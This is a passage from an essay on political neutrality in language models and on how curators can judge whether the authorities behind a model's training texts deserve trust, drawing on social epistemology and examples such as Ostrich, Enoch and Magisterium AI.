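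The third premise is therefore nearly false for the dosage table and true for abortion, and most disputed questions are somewhere between them.

### Balanced corpora

If values can't be removed from source selection, a curator might still try to treat them evenly. The simplest way is to give each side the same amount of text, but the curator must then count the sides again. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' gun control example has six viewpoints. In it, 61% of participants held that stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held a mixed position. An answer that presents only these two viewpoints scores 0.33 for coverage if every viewpoint counts equally, and 0.66 if each counts in proportion to its supporters. A curator who gave all six equal space would give the majority view a sixth of the corpus. The definition of neutrality that Vlahos and colleagues gave their judging models requires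 significant viewpoints to appear "fairly and proportionally", but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to.

Equal space is also wrong where the evidence is unequal, as with Nanjing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) avoids this with a framework based on interviews with senior experts. The framework applies different standards to factual questions and "should" questions, and it faults answers that present weakly and strongly supported claims as equals. So far it covers only the American left and right, and the best result an answer can get is "approximate neutrality".

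Balanced texts don't guarantee a balanced model. In the economics experiment, even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. Political philosophers have long distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some ways of life. A curator who aims for neutrality by refusing to select texts by their conclusions can still produce a model that leans to one side.

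### Models that present several views

A developer can train the model to set out the main positions in its answers instead of balancing the corpus. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested how much people approve of such answers. They define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

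| Answer by GPT 5.4 | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people approved of an answer only slightly less when it also included the other side. On abortion, one of the hardest issues, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer written for them. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the issue doesn't have two sides.

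Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values. They would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. That restriction is essential because an answer about the climate could win equal approval from both sides by being vague. They also say openly that their definition is meant to preserve an information source that opposing groups can trust, which is a good aim but also a value.

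Presenting several views requires a list of the views worth presenting. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of the views people support that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people support. If people hold six views and an answer presents four, three of which are among the six, coverage is 3/6 and validity is 3/4. Without the validity measure, a model could improve its score by listing every position it can invent.

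Neither measure checks whether a view is true. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a definition on which an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition would count any popular falsehood as reasonable. They avoid this problem by asking about values, as Stray and colleagues do, but a chatbot also has to answer questions of fact.

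The eight current models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested adequately represented only 35% to 41% of viewpoints on average. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models present fewer views once a user reveals a belief, which is when the user may most need to hear the others. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that scores for covering more views and for seeming neutral are moderately negatively correlated. A model can also appear neutral by listing facts about both sides and refusing to assess them, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) calls "verdict avoidance", but doing this when asked about the history of Nanjing would be a failure to answer.

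### Many models with declared sources

Another possibility is for developers to offer models with different views, such as a Catholic one, a secular one and a libertarian one, rather than trying to make any single model neutral. They could disclose each model's sources and let users choose or compare models. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "neutrality through diversity" and compare it to a free press. They also propose a label, similar to a nutrition label, listing a model's political leanings and where they come from.

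Declared sources let users see whose values a model reflects. Magisterium AI declares its sources fairly well, and its developer does not have to persuade anyone that the selection is neutral. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias, and they note that people tend to prefer models that agree with them. Different companies' models may also leave out the same viewpoints. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of their eight models represented it, coverage rose only to about 69%. Those were general models, and a set built on deliberately different sources might do better. On factual questions, though, adding models can also add wrong answers.

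### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible because a moderate position is still a position, silence can help whichever side is stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. However, they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as something that can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Some, such as refusing, avoiding the question, presenting all reasonable views or labelling the bias, apply to a single answer. Others apply to a whole system or to all the systems in use.

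Each method has a drawback. Refusal treats the sides evenly but is useless to someone who needs the information. Presenting many views can overload readers and give weak claims undeserved respect. Treating all users alike limits personalisation, while matching each user's politics may reinforce their biases. These trade-offs are a good reason to choose the method based on the type of question, as Fisher and colleagues recommend.

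Sorting the questions takes judgment too. Fisher and colleagues name "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a difficult case for a fixed set of rules. The question is politically controversial but factual, and the evidence that humans are the main cause is overwhelming. A model that presented it as an open debate would mislead people.

For their test, Fisher and colleagues decided that questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights need a direct answer, not a survey of opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of these questions, which they counted as a departure from the desired behaviour. Most people would probably agree, from a shared moral conviction, that a model needn't offer a case for slavery. The researchers call their choice of desired answers subjective.

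## How to judge whether a chosen authority deserves trust

Most people who ask a chatbot about ivermectin can't read a clinical trial well enough to find its faults. Curators have the same problem when they choose texts outside their own field. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem, in which someone without expertise has to decide which self-described experts to believe. Plato raised the question in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

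### Why everyone depends on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that nobody can live by believing only what they have checked themselves. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, but he has no evidence of his own for either. He can still have good reasons to think that someone else has done the necessary research, and he argues that this makes his belief rational even if he couldn't follow the research. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

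Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layman may raise objections but has to let the experts judge them. On this view, people who follow Temiz's advice to do their own research will often end up with worse beliefs than their doctor's. Hardwig allows a layman to reject an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

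He also points out that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. With Ostrich, the chain runs from the user to the model, to Temiz, to an author, and perhaps to a study. The user can't see the last two links, whereas a citation in Magisterium AI leads directly to a Church document.

### When deferring is rational

Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* goes further than Hardwig. Zagzebski (2014) summarises its argument in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. We have to trust our own faculties, because any test of those faculties would rely on them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires us to place some trust in other people too. When we conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than we are to be right on a subject, that person's belief should replace our own reasons rather than add to them. Zagzebski calls this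 pre-emption.

Suppose a doctor answers 90% of questions about drugs correctly, and a patient working alone answers 65% correctly. A patient who always defers to the doctor is right 90% of the time, while one who overrules the doctor on a random fifth of the questions is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85% of the time. Overruling the doctor helps only if the patient can pick out the questions the doctor gets wrong. Sometimes a patient can, for example when a prescription lists ten times the dose on the packet. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that discarding all of one's own reasons leads to problematic results.

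Deference also has to be independent of content, as Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* explains: a person who defers to an authority would have had the same reason to accept the opposite conclusion if the authority had reached it. Temiz keeps or discards training runs partly based on the resulting models' answers. If his favourite writers had decided that ivermectin doesn't work, he might have changed his mind, or he might have looked for other writers. A curator who would have looked for other writers isn't deferring to anyone, and the chosen writers' reputations don't support the view.

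Zagzebski's second justification for deferring to an authority is that beliefs taken from it will survive a person's later reflection better than beliefs the person works out alone. This standard is too easy to meet. A loyal reader of Natural News could take beliefs from Enoch and find that they survive for years, because the same source supplies an answer to every objection. Baril similarly objects that someone who rejects an unwelcome fact for the sake of inner harmony is less rational than someone who faces it. Readers therefore need evidence about the authority from other sources.

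### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman thinks novices can get evidence about which experts to trust, and lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a modest sign of expertise. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because coached witnesses give them too. Fluency in a language model is no evidence of expertise, since its output is fluent whether its training texts were right or wrong. A model's claim that the large ivermectin trials were flawed deserves little weight until it comes with a specific flaw that someone can look for.

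Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the student has mastered methods they accept. A degree therefore deserves only as much trust as the methods of its field. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for the expertise of many mental health professionals despite their credentials. Credentials also apply to a limited subject, so they don't give a cardiologist special standing on bitcoin or a bishop special standing on vaccines. Adams claims that his "wellness coach" knows more about health than any human doctor, but he built it, so his appraisal is not independent.

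A source's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Adams sells supplements, and the companies behind general models have commercial reasons to avoid upsetting customers and regulators. An interest is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it doesn't make the opposite claim true. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the colleagues who would confirm a claim have the same bias.

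Track records may be the best evidence of whether an authority deserves trust. In Goldman's example, hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Likewise, a car owner who couldn't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car starts after a repair. Once some experts have proved themselves in this way, a novice has reason to trust the people they trained and recommend. But novices seldom have the track records of the experts who disagree.

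### Ten followers and one teacher

The agreement of other experts is the kind of evidence that curators most often misuse. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He uses Bayes' rule to show that their number doesn't matter. Suppose X endorses a claim H. The odds that H is true are then multiplied by

P(X endorses H | H is true) / P(X endorses H | H is false)

If Y then agrees with X, the odds are multiplied again, by

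P(Y agrees | X endorses H, H is true) / P(Y agrees | X endorses H, H is false)

If a teacher endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, so a claim that started at 50% rises to 80%. A follower who always repeats the teacher will then agree whether the claim is true or false, so the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds. After ten such followers have agreed, the claim is still at 80%. Followers who repeat only 40% of what the teacher endorses also add nothing if they are as likely to repeat the false claims as the true ones.

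Followers who do some checking are much more useful. Suppose each accepts 90% of the true claims that the teacher endorses and 60% of the false ones. One such follower's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5, which raises its probability from 80% to 86%. Acceptance by ten who check separately multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability from 80% to 99.6%.

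Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Most scientists who accept climate change rely on specialists and have never analysed the data themselves, but their agreement still counts if they had good reasons for choosing those specialists. This seems right, and the formula can accommodate it. The choice of teacher is a kind of check, because people who would have abandoned an unreliable teacher are more likely to be following one who is right.

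Next-token training cannot distinguish independent evidence from repetition. If 50 posts about ivermectin all repeat one doctor, the loss counts them as 50 examples, just as it would count posts from 50 doctors who had each run a trial. General models have the same weakness. Deduplication removes exact and near copies of a news agency's story, but it can miss versions that newspapers have rewritten.

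Agreement among authors can be worthless as evidence even if they have never heard of each other. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks trusted peers because they believe in it too. Each peer may have reached that view alone, but selecting them for it guaranteed that they would agree, just as collecting only favourable studies guarantees a favourable result. If Adams chose his 1,000 authors this way, their number mostly reflects how he searched and is very weak evidence about health.

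Merging models has similar limits. The July 2026 Ostrich is the average of two earlier fine-tunes. If the errors of n models each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of their answers has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If two models' errors are unrelated, averaging the models halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging two models lowers the variance by only 5%, and adding more models can never lower it by more than 10%. Temiz averages weights rather than answers, so these figures are only a rough guide. Averaging can remove the quirks of a single run, but an error that all the training texts share will remain. General models also learn from overlapping crawls of the web, so the same answer from three of them is weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

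### Which projects resemble echo chambers

Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside evidence. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear other voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust those voices in advance. Members must share certain core beliefs, including reasons to think outsiders are dishonest or corrupt. Hearing the missing evidence can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members were told to expect it. When an armed man searched a Washington pizza restaurant for the child prisoners described in an online conspiracy theory and found none, believers decided he was a paid actor.

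The historical models are close to pure bubbles, because their corpora leave out everything after a certain year but this cutoff doesn't train them to distrust later writers. China's rules on sources also work by omission, although official texts could add distrust if they presented foreign reporting as hostile.

Ostrich has some features of an echo chamber, since its answers on ivermectin give users a reason to dismiss future trials. But Temiz publishes Gemma's answers beside his own model's and invites outsiders to contribute, which a closed group would be unlikely to do. Enoch better fits Nguyen's description of an echo chamber, since Adams presents it as the only AI "trained on reality" and its published answers describe climate science as a hoax. However, Adams chose these few examples, so they don't show how Enoch treats outside evidence in general.

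Magisterium AI relies on a restricted set of sources, but users know this, and it cites documents they can read. Sanders's contrast between Church teaching and "the noise of the world" is unflattering to outsiders, but he plans for Ephrem to show users the outside answer too. The system would become an echo chamber if it taught users that secular advice is dishonest because it is secular.

Distrusting outsiders can be justified. Nguyen points out that an anti-Nazi in Germany in the 1930s would have been right to distrust most of the people and institutions around them. He also immediately rejects some sources, such as groups that favour therapy to change people's sexual orientation. The mistake is to distrust a source only because it is an outsider, rather than because of its record. A general model that dismissed every claim from an alternative health site, including the correct ones, would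 make the same mistake in the other direction.

### The best case for the dissenters

Official advice on peanuts illustrates what worries dissenters. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergies to keep them off peanuts until the age of three. A randomised trial published in 2015 found that about 17% of high-risk children who avoided peanuts had developed the allergy by the age of five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly from infancy, so the official advice had probably caused allergies for years. Earlier experts made worse mistakes about women and race, and the antidepressant trials show how companies can distort medical literature.

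In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not much more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a good reason to prefer a trial to a panel's opinion. But it gives no reason to prefer one set of experts over another, because it applies to Temiz's favourite writers as much as to a health agency.

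An institution's error rate doesn't show that its critics are more reliable. Suppose a health agency answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong, and a critic disagrees with it on 20 of them. If those 20 include all 10 of the agency's mistakes, the critic is right in half the disputes and, like the agency, right on 90 questions overall. If they include only five of the mistakes, the critic is right on 80. A critic who often disagrees with a fairly reliable agency has to be very good at spotting its mistakes just to match its accuracy.

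The explanation that drug companies suppress cheap treatments can also be tested. Private charitable funds paid for the TOGETHER trial of ivermectin, and the US government paid for ACTIV-6. Early in the pandemic, a large publicly funded British trial found that dexamethasone, an old steroid that any company can make, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors around the world soon adopted it. The institutions that rejected ivermectin accepted a cheap drug when the trial results supported it.

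The dissenters' case therefore supports public trial registers, funding for research that no company would pay for, and archives of material that platforms delete. It also supports models that report how strong the evidence is instead of repeating official advice as certain. It doesn't support any particular claim about soy or ivermectin, which needs its own evidence. For peanuts, researchers got that evidence by running a trial that could have supported either side.

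### Whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong

Judging whether an authority deserves trust depends largely on finding out later who was right, and with moral questions we may never find out. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if recognising an expert in it takes expertise and no connected subject offers an outside test. Morality is a plausible example. People with poor moral judgment may pick advisers with the same faults, and those advisers will then recommend others like themselves.

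Some philosophers still think moral expertise is possible. Singer (2024) recalls publishing an article called "Moral Experts" in 1972. Its argument, which appears in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, is that people making moral decisions have to gather facts, decide which are relevant, combine them with a moral position and watch for bias, such as wanting to go on eating meat. Someone who knows moral concepts well and has plenty of time should therefore reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

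In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it. Philosophers have an interest in that answer, though. Archard (2011) disagrees in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*. He argues that moral theories ultimately rest on a common-sense morality that ordinary people already have, but he doesn't think that disagreement among philosophers settles the matter.

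Singer's argument works best for expertise in reasoning, but people who reason well can still disagree. Singer himself concluded that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Catholic theologians with just as much training and time to think consider this murder. A curator training a model on moral experts would still have to choose between them.

Perhaps you shouldn't simply obey even a reliable moral adviser. You would normally follow a stranger's directions to the butcher's, but if the stranger added that eating meat is wrong, it would be odd to go home for that reason alone. McGrath (2009), in *The puzzle of pure moral deference*, asks why this is odd, since deferring on morality should be as ordinary as asking for directions if there are moral facts and some people know them better than others.

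Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that we should aim for moral understanding as well as true beliefs. In her example, Eleanor takes a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out what follows for leather or eggs. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that acting on deference lacks moral worth because the person isn't responding to the reasons that make the action right. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains more simply that moral deference seems odd because we usually see other people as our equals in moral judgment, and deferring to an equal is odd on any subject.

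These are reasons to want more than testimony, but they don't show that relying on it is wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues against Hills that knowledge without understanding may be less than ideal but still better than nothing. The stakes also matter. A judge who suspects himself of prejudice against a defendant should listen to a fairer colleague, even if he can't yet see his own mistake, because the defendant has more interest in a just sentence than in the judge's moral development.

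If God knows what is right and has revealed some of it, a believer who defers to revelation is not deferring to an equal. Zagzebski, who defends the authority of the Catholic Church, accepts that testimony can't give someone moral understanding, but thinks other people can help them develop it. Many believers would say that they follow a teaching first and come to understand it through practice. Zagzebski thinks traditions that formed around people such as Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha preserve wisdom that changing fashions might otherwise destroy. She also accepts that a believer may conclude that the Church is wrong on a particular point, although a believer who does so often will have less reason to trust it in general.

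The answer is coherent, but it persuades only people who already have reason to think that the revelation is genuine and that the Church interprets it reliably. It also justifies trusting the Church, not a chatbot, so a Catholic who deferred to Magisterium AI's overstated answer about women deacons would not have been deferring to the Church.

On moral questions, a model is most useful when it gives reasons along with its conclusion. Eleanor could test an argument about animal suffering by asking whether it applies to eggs, whereas a bare verdict would help her no more than her friend did. If the argument comes from a religious text, the model should name the text, because a believer and an atheist will give it different weight.

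### Tests that any curator could accept

A test is fair if its rules don't depend on which side turns out to be right. Four such tests would cover most of the problems with curated models.

A published list of sources is the simplest tool for judging whether a chosen authority deserves trust. It should give each source's share of the training text, counting repeats, and name the sources the curator considered but rejected, with the reason for each. Readers could then look for authors who rely on the same few people, and check whether the curator rejected weak studies on both sides. Listing titles doesn't infringe copyright, even if the curator can't publish the texts.

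A curator can build a track record from questions that were open when the chosen authors wrote about them and that later evidence settled. The model itself may have learned the outcome in pretraining, so it is safer to score the authors' own dated statements, or to fine-tune a base model whose training data ended before the outcome. Confident errors should cost more than cautious ones. The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, does this by averaging

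(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of a claim and o is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Suppose six out of ten claims were true. An author who gave each a probability of 90% scores 0.33. One who gave each 60% scores 0.24, and one who always said 50% scores 0.25. The confident author did worse than someone who admitted to knowing nothing.

Luck can produce an impressive record. If 200 authors guess the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, about a dozen of them will get at least 14 right. A curator who picks those dozen has selected only for luck, and needs to test them on new questions after picking them.

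Independent judges are necessary because curators like their own models' answers. A blind test on questions agreed in advance would suit Ostrich, Enoch and any other curated model. Agreement with models that the curator admires, as on Temiz's leaderboard, isn't an independent test. For Catholic teaching, the judges need to know the theology but don't have to believe it.

Retraining with a source removed shows what the model took from that source. The curator trains one copy on everything and another on everything except one author, then compares their answers. The curator needs to train each version several times because answers also vary by chance. If authors copy one another, removing one may change nothing because the others still supply the same claims, so the curator should also remove the whole group at once. With retrieval, the curator can take the documents out of the store and ask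 again without retraining.

| Test | Health models (Ostrich, Enoch) | Catholic system (Magisterium AI) | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | Outline only | Sources cited with answers | Rarely detailed; Olmo 3 is an exception |
| Questions settled later | Ostrich wrong on ivermectin; no systematic record for either | Possible for facts about Church rulings, but not for whether a doctrine is true | Gemma 3 right on ivermectin; standard medical exams contain few such questions |
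| Independent judges | No blind test published | Ang's three questions, not blind | Many outside tests, but few on disputed treatments |
| Source removed | Affordable with QLoRA; no results published | Easy, by removing documents | Possible for open models, but costly for pretraining data |

None of these systems has passed all four tests. The general models gave a better answer on ivermectin, but their developers should still publish their sources. Temiz could run the last test with little extra work, since he already trains separate copies of his model on different sets of texts. If he published each copy's answers next to the names of its sources, readers could see which authors had changed its advice on ivermectin.
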